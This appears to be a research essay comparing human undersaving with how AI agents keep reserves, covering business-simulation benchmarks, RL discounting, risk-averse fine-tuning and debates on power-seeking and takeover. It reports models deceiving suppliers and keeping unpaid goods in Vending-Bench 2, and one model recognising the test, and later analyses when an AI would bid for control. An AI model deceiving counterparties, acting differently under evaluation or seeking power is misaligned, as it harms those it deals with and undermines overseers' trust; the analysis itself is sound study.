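A developer can therefore make the same model patient or impatient without changing how much computation it has. People's patience also varies with circumstances, but nobody can set it directly. A developer could correct an AI agent that kept too small a reserve because it undervalued the future much more easily than a person could overcome present bias. Steering would not help an agent that valued the future properly but failed to foresee how much it would need.

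### Agents that run a business

Tests in which AI agents manage money over long periods come closer to showing how they treat their own resources. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay daily fees. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

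| Model | Final balance as a multiple of the starting money | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 times | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 29 times | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 times | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 times | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 times | $9,235 |

These results come from the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Even the best of these agents could have done much better. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000.

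A large final balance does not show that an agent has a precautionary motive. The agent's task is to make money, so it gains nothing from consuming now. It needs to keep enough cash to pay its fees, but the score doesn't separate that reserve from profit. Some of the profit also came from dishonesty. GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

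The result for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, is hard to interpret for another reason: the model recognised the test and recalled details from a paper about it. It came only 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, and it placed only small orders, so it couldn't get wholesale prices. Small orders keep more cash in hand, but they may not be a sign of prudence here, because the model might behave differently if it thought the business was real.

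Other tests make it easier to go bankrupt. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a simulated startup for a year, with a growing payroll and some clients who acted against them. Each model started with $200,000, and only three consistently ended with more than that. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged $1.27 million. One common mistake was taking on too many tasks at once.

In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), agents managed a company's finances through changing conditions. Only 16 percent of attempts lasted to the end, and five of the 11 models never got that far. Human experts with the same tools and information did far better. Unlike most of the agents, they checked the accounts regularly and acted decisively when conditions were good. The agents could analyse individual problems well, but their failures look more like inattention than impatience. An agent that loses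 track of its cash may not notice that it needs to raise more until it is too late.

*CEO-Bench* (2026) reports that most leading models also struggled to avoid bankruptcy, and that several survivors ended with less cash than they started with. A simple fixed rule finished with $15.76 million, more than any model. The comparison favours the rule, because the researchers tried many versions and reported the best, while each agent had to find a strategy as it went along. Still, the result shows that surviving did not require sophisticated planning.

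Some of the better agents planned for bad outcomes. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program to predict its cash from the number of customers and cancellations, and the best agents' programs included forecasts for good, average and very bad weeks. An agent with these forecasts can calculate how much cash it needs to survive a bad week, a calculation many households never make.

Bankruptcies in these tests are weak evidence that AI agents undersave, because an agent can also run out of money by setting its prices too low or choosing bad contracts. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), where models ran coffee roasters for 90 simulated days, the most profitable models charged higher prices, and the most profitable of all also paid much less for its supplies. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents start real businesses. Eight of the businesses listed had made no more than four sales each and lost between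 18 and 503 dollars. Those losses are better evidence about the agents' business ideas than about their willingness to save.

Researchers could test whether an agent saves against risk by making its expenses less predictable, keeping the average the same, and measuring how much more cash it held. They would also need to check whether it used that cash when a large bill arrived, because GPT-5.2's advice suggests that a model can identify a reserve as important without identifying when to spend it.

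## Whether training and competition would remove undersaving

AI agents that run out of money in business simulations might learn not to, because developers can train them on the same problem thousands of times. To conclude that training will remove undersaving, we need four premises:

1. Undersaving lowers an agent's long-run performance.
2. Training scores that long-run performance.
3. The optimisation is strong enough to correct the fault.
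4. The correction carries over to situations that did not occur in training.

Undersaving, in the sense of saving less than would maximise long-run performance, always does some harm, but sometimes very little. In the two-period example with an income of 150 or 50, a patient agent that never saves loses the equivalent of 0.9 percent of its consumption. With an income of 180 or 20, it loses 8.7 percent. Training is more likely to correct undersaving in the second case because the loss is larger.

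An agent scored on total profit can also lose by undersaving. Suppose a business earns 10 a day for 100 days and has a 20 percent chance of getting a bill on day 50 that will close it if it has no reserve. Going without a reserve costs 100 on average, so a reserve that reduces profits by 30 is worth having.

### How training sets an agent's patience

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise the sum of its future rewards. Most methods multiply each reward by a training discount factor once for every step of delay. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. A reward 500 steps away has a weight of 0.007 with a factor of 0.99, and 0.61 with a factor of 0.999. The effective horizon, a rough measure of how far ahead the agent looks, is 1/(1 − factor), which gives 100 steps for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999.

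A time step might last a fraction of a second for a robot, or a day for an agent that runs a shop. With daily steps, a discount factor of 0.99 makes an agent more impatient about the coming year than O'Donoghue and Rabin thought any person was.

Suppose an emergency has a one-in-1,000 chance of striking at each step, and an unprepared agent loses 5 units when it does. The agent can prevent that loss by giving up 1 unit now to build a reserve.

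| Training | Value of the reserve to the agent | Worth paying 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor of 0.99, no fixed end | 0.45 | No |
| Discount factor of 0.999, no fixed end | 2.50 | Yes |
| No discounting, ends after 100 steps | 0.48 | No |
| No discounting, ends after 1,000 steps | 3.16 | Yes |

Ending training episodes early therefore has much the same effect as discounting heavily. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that tasks of fixed length need no discount factor, and that omitting one avoids favouring short-term rewards. But an agent trained this way has no reason to prepare for anything after the last step. Scoring the money left at the end, as Vending-Bench 2 does, only partly solves this, because it counts each dollar at face value even though a dollar that prevented a bankruptcy the following month would be worth more.

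Developers often choose a discount factor because it makes learning easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) used 0.99 as its default and found that higher values helped the agent plan further ahead but made learning less stable. In *Reward Tweaking* (2020), a standard algorithm failed on a task of limited length once the factor rose above 0.99. The paper kept the short horizon and changed the rewards so that an agent that looks only a little way ahead would still do well over the whole task. A developer could similarly reward an agent directly for keeping a reserve.

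*XQCfD* (2026) follows a rule that sets the effective horizon to a fifth of the episode's length. In an episode of 500 steps, this gives a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward at the end has a weight of 0.007. The rule also caps the discount factor at 0.995, so the effective horizon is at most 200 steps, however long the task is.

Discounting can make an agent take risks to finish sooner. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to train reasoning models to reach correct answers in fewer steps, and analyses a choice between a quick method that may fail and a slower one that always works. Suppose the quick method takes one step and succeeds 80 percent of the time, while the reliable one takes two steps 90 percent of the time and three steps otherwise. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the reliable method at 0.80 and the quick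 one at 0.72. With a factor of 0.7, the values are 0.48 and 0.56, so the agent chooses the quick method. The paper therefore requires a discount factor high enough that reliability comes first.

### When a short horizon scores better

A short-sighted agent may get the best score even if training scores performance over the whole task. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguished the discount factor that defines a task from the one an agent uses to plan. They generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions, and used a discount factor of 0.99 to score agents. The agents used 5 to 50 short records of random behaviour to estimate how each problem worked, then planned as if their estimates were correct.

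Even with the most data, the best discount factor for planning was below 0.65 on average. That gives an effective planning horizon of less than three steps, although the agents' scores depended on about 100 steps.

Looking further ahead gives an agent more plans to choose from, and some of them will look good only because of errors in its estimates. Suppose an agent can take 1 now or pursue one of 20 long projects that are all worth nothing. If its estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking project will seem to be worth about 1.9 on average, so the agent will usually give up the 1. If it halves its estimates for the long projects, the best-looking one will seem to be worth about 0.9 on average, and the agent will correctly take the 1 more often.

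Jiang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an agent can lose by planning with an inaccurate model. The part of the limit due to model errors grows at least with the square of the effective horizon and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. Looking 100 steps ahead instead of 10 therefore makes that part at least 100 times as large, and offsetting the increase would take at least 10,000 times as much data. Actual losses can be much smaller than the limit.

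Limited computation had a similar effect. In another experiment, the agent had an accurate model of its task but could not examine every possible future, so it simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 of them before acting. In each case it did best with an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

These experiments are evidence against the prediction that tighter limits on computation lead to more stockpiling. An agent with little computation may perform best when it ignores the distant future, and strong optimisation would then make it more short-sighted. However, the agents tested did not allow for their own errors, and an agent that did might gain more from keeping a reserve than from ignoring the future.

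Later work suggests that this pressure weakens as agents improve. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also found that the best discount factor rises as the agent's model becomes more accurate, and *POMRL* (2022) found the same when the agent starts with reliable knowledge of how its task works. The best discount factor also depends on the task. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used ten different discount factors to train agents to forage in a simple grid. The best effective horizon was about 16 steps for some arrangements of rewards and 32 for others with a wider spread. The one setting without discounting was not the best for any of these arrangements.

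A short horizon can also lead to arbitrarily large losses. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a task in which the agent ignores a reward just beyond its horizon, and that reward can be any size. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) says that lowering the discount factor, which shortens the horizon, is not feasible when a task is long and rewards are rare. Developers who want agents to work for months therefore have a strong reason to lengthen the agents' horizons.

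Training may still leave agents poorly prepared for emergencies. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) notes that a few situations can require a much higher discount factor than the rest. According to *AdaGamma* (2026), most deep reinforcement learning uses one fixed factor throughout. A factor that works well in ordinary conditions could therefore be too low for the few decisions that determine whether an agent survives an emergency.

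### Why standard training contains no present bias

A low training discount factor makes an agent impatient, but it doesn't make the agent abandon its plans. Strotz showed that when discounting depends only on delay, an agent will always keep to its plans only if each step of delay reduces value by the same proportion. Reinforcement learning normally discounts this way. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) extended the result to agents whose discounting changes as they age. Such an agent keeps to its plans if the relative weights it gives to any two future dates never change.

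An agent that knows its task ends at step 100 meets this condition, but one that always looks two steps ahead does not, because its horizon moves forward with it. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent can collect 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. The agent that looks two steps ahead plans to wait once and take the 2/3. At the next step it sees that waiting again would bring 3/4, so it waits again. The same thing happens at every step, so it never collects anything. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 waits twice and takes the 3/4.

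Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested this in a simulation. At each step, an agent could take a reward of 4 or continue toward a reward of 1,000 that took six steps to reach. With ordinary discounting, they detected no changes of plan at any discount factor. With one setting of hyperbolic discounting, the agent changed its plan at all 200 steps. It always intended to take the small reward once more and then work toward the large one. It earned 792, while a far-sighted agent earned 33,000.

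Training with a constant discount factor therefore does not reward an agent for present bias. The agent could still learn the wrong values, as Kaplowitz's simulated households did, or acquire the bias in some other way.

### What language models take from human text

Language models learn to imitate human writing before they receive any reward for completing tasks. Since people often give in to temptation and write about it, a model could learn present bias from them.

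Researchers have tried to find which stage of training produces biases in general. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found that instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of how to respond to requests, made several biases stronger, but did not establish where they came from. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) then took two models that had learned from different text and different instructions, and trained each model three times on each set of instructions. They measured 32 biases, including loss aversion and a preference for the status quo.

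Models that started from the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models that received the same instructions. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how clearly groups separate, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by instructions scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped a lot, but the researchers found the same pattern in two other families of models.

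One of the 32 was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Before instruction tuning, both models scored close to zero on one test of it. Afterwards, one scored 0.50 and the other −0.32, and most versions kept the same direction when the researchers swapped the instructions. Pretraining may therefore give a model a tendency that appears only after further training.

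If present bias behaves like these biases, a little fine-tuning may not remove it. But the models were small, and instruction tuning only teaches a model to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning on long tasks might correct more of the bias, because it lets the model run out of money and learn from the result.

It is also uncertain how much present bias models have for training to correct. Most of the models that Tak and colleagues tested had no orderly time preference. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked a model why it had switched from an earlier payment to a later one, it answered that people often discount hyperbolically. But every choice had been between a payment in one week and a payment in four weeks, and choices over a single pair of dates cannot reveal hyperbolic discounting. The model may have been repeating claims about people from its training data.

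### Caution as a design choice

Developers can train a model to have a particular attitude to risk, so they don't have to wait for training to produce the right one. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, began by measuring how 12 models chose between investments with different average returns and risks. All 12 were risk-averse, and the most averse was nearly four times as averse as the least. Erdem and Ashok, by contrast, found that models valued a gamble at about its average payoff.

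Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to have one of two levels of risk aversion. They scored each investment as

average return − penalty × (standard deviation² + average return²),

and trained the model until its preferences matched these scores. With a target penalty of 0.0001, the model's choices between new investments implied a penalty of 0.000087. With a target of 0.0045, they implied 0.00456. An agent with the lower target would choose a 10 percent return with a standard deviation of 40 over a 6 percent return with a standard deviation of 10. An agent with the higher target would do the opposite.

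However, this kind of caution would not lead an agent to save against an uncertain income. The formula is the expected value of a quadratic utility function, which makes an agent averse to risk but not prudent. A developer who wants an agent to build up a reserve has to choose a different target.

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) includes a training target that would lead a model to save against risk, the logarithmic utility from the two-period example. After fine-tuning, a version of the same Llama model made the same choice as the target in 92.2 percent of new gambles. A perfect copy of the target would have matched it in only 94.3 percent, because the target's choices were partly random. Showing models up to 40 examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning them did not work.

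The new attitude carried over only partly. With four options instead of two, the model made the target choice 77.8 percent of the time, compared with 86.2 percent for a perfect copy. Wang and colleagues also gave several fine-tuned models a questionnaire, and the models' answers about financial risks changed much more than those about health, ethics, leisure and social life. An agent that has learned to keep cash in reserve might therefore still use up its computing budget or leave no time for delays.

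Buchanan and Foster tested only immediate, one-letter answers about investments, so a model that reasons at length or manages a business might not keep the attitude to risk they gave it. A developer may also want different levels of caution for different tasks. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model whose risk aversion users can adjust without retraining. They aimed to prevent rare but severe harmful outputs rather than to manage money.

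### Which savers come to own the wealth

Competition might remove undersaving even if training doesn't, because agents that save well should gradually come to own more. A related idea in economics, the market selection hypothesis, is that markets favour people with correct beliefs. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that if people choose how much to save and have the same discount factor, those who predict most accurately prosper most. According to Sandroni, Blume and Easley had earlier shown that if everyone follows the same savings rule, those who invest to maximise the expected logarithm of their next outcome eventually hold all the wealth. But if nobody invests this way, the people who prosper most need not be the best forecasters.

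Blume and Easley (2006) found in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that when markets are complete, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives in the long run. In a complete market, people can insure against anything because they can trade claims on every possible future event.

Suppose two people in such a market have logarithmic utility, accurate beliefs and equal consumption at the start, but one has a yearly discount factor of 0.96 and the other 0.95. The more patient person has 74 percent of their combined consumption after 100 years and 99.5 percent after 500. Now suppose half of all years are bad, but the more patient person thinks only 40 percent are. In the long run, this mistake has the same effect on their share as reducing their discount factor by 2 percent, to 0.941, so the less patient person ends up with almost all the consumption. If the more patient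 person's discount factor were 0.98, they would end up with almost all of it despite the mistake.

In a complete market, competition of this kind favours patience and accurate forecasts but not prudence, because attitudes to risk don't affect who survives. People also have little need for a precautionary reserve there, because they can buy insurance instead. Most households face incomplete markets, where Blume and Easley found that attitudes to risk can affect survival and that the market may not favour accurate beliefs. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) adds that selection can also fail if consumption grows too quickly or if discount factors and beliefs are correlated. We therefore can't assume that competition rewards precautionary saving when markets are incomplete, which is when people need it most.

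### Why people still save too little

Markets transfer wealth away from people who save badly, but they don't remove those people or change how they think. Someone with no savings can still earn a wage and raise children. The transfer is also slow compared with a human life, as the example of the two savers shows. Lenders profit from customers who overspend, so competition gives lenders little reason to help them stop.

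Evolution does affect who is born, but it favours people who leave more descendants, whether or not they retire comfortably. Saving for decades would have done little for our ancestors if their stores rotted or someone stole them. Evolution may also have corrected impatience only in familiar situations, which could explain why monkeys in research that Gabaix and Laibson cite were patient only when a task resembled foraging. Training could likewise make an AI agent careful only in the simulations it practises on.

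Developers can replace an unsuccessful model much faster than evolution can change people, but they and their customers may judge agents on short trials. If there is a 2 percent chance of an emergency each month, 98 percent of one-month trials will not include an emergency. In those trials, an agent that invests all its cash will usually look better than one that keeps a reserve. Competition could then favour the agent that undersaves, unless developers test what happens when a large bill arrives.

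## Where the comparison between people and AI agents holds and where it fails

AI agents may keep too small a reserve, as people do, if their developers never test them in an emergency. This seems to count against the argument that an agent with limited computation will stockpile resources, but we need to see which step it affects:

1. An agent with limited computation cannot foresee all its needs.
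2. General-purpose resources, such as money and computing power, would meet many of the needs it cannot foresee.
3. The agent recognises this.
4. It therefore accumulates more than it would with unlimited computation.

The human evidence mainly weakens premise 3. People cannot foresee all their needs, and money covers most household emergencies, but many people don't suspect they need a reserve. Most homeowners in high-risk flood zones, for example, underestimate the chance of a flood.

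Other causes of low saving, such as present bias and public benefits, don't undermine the conclusion. It compares an agent with a version of itself that has the same preferences and circumstances but unlimited computation, and these causes reduce the saving of both versions. We therefore can't tell from a small bank balance whether poor foresight has raised or lowered a person's saving.

The conclusion can fail even if the agent knows its limits, because an agent with perfect foresight also saves when it foresees trouble. Suppose the patient agent in the two-period example cannot borrow. If it knows only that its next income will be 150 or 50, it saves 11.2. With perfect foresight, it would save 25 before the lower income and nothing before the higher one, for an average of 12.5.

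When the need is rare, by contrast, the agent saves more on average if it knows only the odds than if it has perfect foresight. If the agent has a 1 percent chance of losing 90 of its next income of 100, it saves 3.3. With perfect foresight, it would save 45 in one case in a hundred, or 0.45 on average. The argument is therefore strongest for rare, large needs, which are the ones people most often overlook.

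Premise 2 is less secure for AI agents than for people, who can buy most of what they need in an emergency. The philosopher Tarsney (2025) warns in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that assuming money, energy or computing power helps with any goal takes "quite a bit of idealization". The philosopher Gallow points out that choosing among more options takes more deliberation. This is hardest for an agent with limited computation. An agent that compared every pair of options would make 45 comparisons with 10 options and 4,950 with 100.

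### Counterparts in AI agents

| Cause of low saving in people | Why it occurs | Nearest counterpart in an AI agent | Effect on accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | People give extra weight to the present | Impatience learned from human text | Lowers it |
| Blurred foresight | Estimates of the future are noisy | Forecasting errors or a short planning horizon | Lowers it, or raises it if the agent expects unforeseen needs |
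| Inattention | Checking and planning take effort | Losing track of cash during a long task | Raises it if the agent allows for its errors, otherwise unclear |
| Misjudged compounding | People don't know or use the method | Failing to do a calculation it could easily do | Either, depending on its goal and future income |
| Scarcity | Urgent needs take up attention | A budget that has nearly run out | Lowers it |
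| Neglect of rare disasters | Few people have experienced one | Training that rarely includes one | Lowers it |
| Slow learning | One lifetime gives few lessons | Too little practice on long tasks | Usually lowers it until the agent has practised more |
| Credit and public benefits | Others bear part of the loss | A developer who covers shortfalls | Lowers it |

Most of these counterparts make an AI agent accumulate less, and poor foresight and inattention make it accumulate more only if premise 3 holds. The comparison is weakest for present bias, which standard training does not reward, and strongest for rare disasters, because people and AI agents alike may never have seen one.

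### What a reserve costs an AI agent

A person who saves goes without something. An AI agent has no hunger, thirst or other bodily urge to spend, so saving may be easier for it. When it saves, it mainly gives up the work the money could have paid for and the time it spends acquiring more.

Gathering resources takes time, which can matter a great deal when there is a deadline. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would only delay the delivery. The philosopher Carlsmith notes that an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into other computers, even if the extra computing power would help. If extra power would double an agent's speed, it is worth getting only if doing so takes less than half the time the task would otherwise need. That limit is five minutes for a ten-minute task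 and two weeks for a four-week one.

Storing notes that might be useful later can also leave a language model less room for its current task, because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

An operator can give an agent a fixed rule, such as always keeping three months' fees in the bank. The agent will then have a reserve even if it doesn't recognise the need for one. But like the habitual saver in the first section, it may not add to the reserve when risks increase. An operator can also set a maximum reserve as easily as a minimum.

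Operators can also run many copies of an agent, which could share what they learn about rare emergencies and pool their reserves. Suppose each of 100 copies has a 1 percent chance of losing 90. Separate reserves would have to total 9,000 to cover every copy, but if the losses are independent, a shared reserve of 360 would be enough 99.7 percent of the time. However, copies have the same flaws, so one fault might affect them all at once. Carlsmith adds that copies may not cooperate, since each might seek resources for itself.

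An agent that checks exact records of its balance does not need to save extra in case it is wrong about how much it has. Many agents in business simulations failed to check their records.

If developers reliably supply what an agent needs, it has little reason to stockpile. The patient agent in the two-period example saved nothing when a benefit guaranteed it 60. An agent that expected that it might lose this support would have reason to save.

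### What helps an agent and what it will pursue

Households build up modest savings, whereas the main worry about AI agents is that they might take control away from people. Carlsmith (2021) set out a six-premise version of this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, proposing that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have reason to seek power over humans if the agents' goals were problematic.

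Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that arguments of this kind need the strongest of three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many agents will pursue power.
- Many agents will pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad says he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Most people pursue money, but few rob banks and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that such arguments also need an account of what it means to promote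 a goal.

Some researchers have tried to prove that agents will seek power. Turner and colleagues (2021) showed that most ways of reassigning an agent's rewards among possible situations favour keeping more options open. Since shutdown leaves no options, most such agents would avoid it.

Thorstad replies by imagining an agent that can enter a large network of harmless states, where it can only count sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same reasoning implies that most agents will enter it. If we doubt this, we should also doubt that the number of options is a good guide to what agents do. Thorstad adds that there are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but this doesn't make him likely to harm her. What an agent wants depends on how it learned its values.

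Gallow assumed that an AI's desires were random and asked what it would probably choose. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and prefer choices that lead to more choices later. For example, suppose it can take only one of ten prizes, offered one per day. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, it will turn down the first nine times out of ten.

He found no general tendency to gather resources or stay alive. An AI that prefers more choices might play Russian roulette if surviving would give it another choice and refusing would end the game.

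Gallow also proved that an AI with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. A commenter on his draft objected that most agents might still begin by acquiring technology or resources. Suppose 90 of 100 outcomes require a tool. An agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two outcomes, but its favourite of all 100 will require the tool 90 percent of the time. Gallow replied that plans for gaining power also tend to leave more to chance, which makes them less likely to be chosen, and that he did not know which effect would be larger.

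Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent whose goals were picked at random is more likely to choose the one that offers more. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so which option the agent prefers depends on its goals.

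Tarsney's proof of this compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one of them and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 25 percent and leave the others at 8.3 percent each. If only one outcome is bad, ruling it out guarantees a good result, while raising the chance of a good outcome still leaves an 8.3 percent chance of the bad one. If only one outcome is good, raising its chance gives the agent a 25 percent chance of getting it, while ruling out a bad outcome gives only 11 percent.

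A reserve is like the power to rule out a bad outcome. An agent satisfied with most outcomes has good reason to want that protection, but less reason to pursue the few outcomes it would like even more.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict little in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Instrumental convergence predicts more if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because that would help with almost any goal. The agent might still not seek power if its alternatives were very good or the drawbacks were too great.

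### A reserve and a bid for control

Keeping a reserve makes sense if its benefits outweigh its modest drawbacks. An agent considering a bid for control has to consider much more. In his later essay, Carlsmith asks how satisfied the agent would be if it didn't try, how much it wants the power, how it feels about what it would have to do, and how much it wants to avoid failing. His example is an employee who has an even chance of succeeding if she tries to steal $10 million from her company. She would have to lie, steal and live in hiding, and she might get caught, whereas an employee who saves a month's pay faces none of these problems.

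An agent can also hold a reserve without taking power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each has complete power over the toppings without depriving the others of it. But when agents want incompatible things, one agent's control limits the others.

Aversion to risk can make an agent both keep a larger reserve and be less willing to gamble it on a bid for control. Suppose an agent has 100 units and could try to seize 1,000,000, but would be left with 10 if it failed. An agent that values every unit equally should try if its chance of success is above about one in 11,000. An agent with logarithmic utility should try only if the chance is above 20 percent, and one with a relative risk aversion of 2 only if it is above 90 percent. In the two-period example with an income of 150 or 50, these three agents have precautionary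 savings of zero, 11.2 and 14.8, respectively.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to have diminishing marginal utility in resources. Such an AI might take 40 dollars for certain over an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, so developers could pay it not to rebel. *Risk-Averse AIs* calculates that developers would have to offer more than half the universe to an AI that valued each additional unit of resources equally and had a 50 percent chance of taking over.

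Risk aversion deters only an agent that has something to lose. If the agent in the example expected to end up with 10 even if it didn't try, it should try no matter how small its chance of success. Developers might therefore reduce the danger by giving AIs what they want when doing so takes few resources. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such wants to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but people with enough food don't need to.

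Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that an AI would stay satisfied. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that people don't stockpile oxygen once they have enough to breathe. But they argue that an AI with many goals would want more resources if even one of those goals could never be fully satisfied. Even after achieving a goal, it might keep using resources to become more certain that it had succeeded, or to protect the result.

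A precautionary motive could therefore grow without limit. Suppose a reserve of 100 units leaves an agent with a 1 percent chance of failure, and each doubling of the reserve halves that chance. The next 100 units reduce it by half a percentage point, and the 200 after that by only a quarter of a point. Each extra unit helps less than the one before, but it still helps. The agent will stop when the drawbacks of acquiring another unit outweigh the benefit, so the argument depends on those drawbacks being very small for a highly capable AI. Gallow objects that we can't assume this without knowing the AI's desires, since a drawback is something the AI doesn't want.

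Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, that pursuing a goal fully is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than pursuing it only to a certain extent. But an agent can limit its savings while still pursuing its goal fully. Carroll's impatient consumers, for example, maximise their utility by keeping to a target stock of wealth. Whether an AI agent would also limit its savings depends on whether it has a better use for extra resources than keeping them or acquiring more.

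Carlsmith agrees that a bid for control is much easier to predict if an AI could take over easily and in many ways. Such an AI would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a method it did not object to, so even a small benefit from control might be enough for it to try. He thinks a single AI might not gain such an advantage, but that people will probably come to depend on AIs not seeking power, either individually or together.

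In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that many people seem unambitious only because they have no easy way to gain vast wealth. The same people may grab all the resources they can in a board game. This doesn't explain why people who could easily build a small emergency fund often fail to, but it could still explain why they seem to lack larger ambitions. No household in the studies of saving could have taken control of the world by saving more, so those studies are weak evidence about whether an AI agent would take control if it could.
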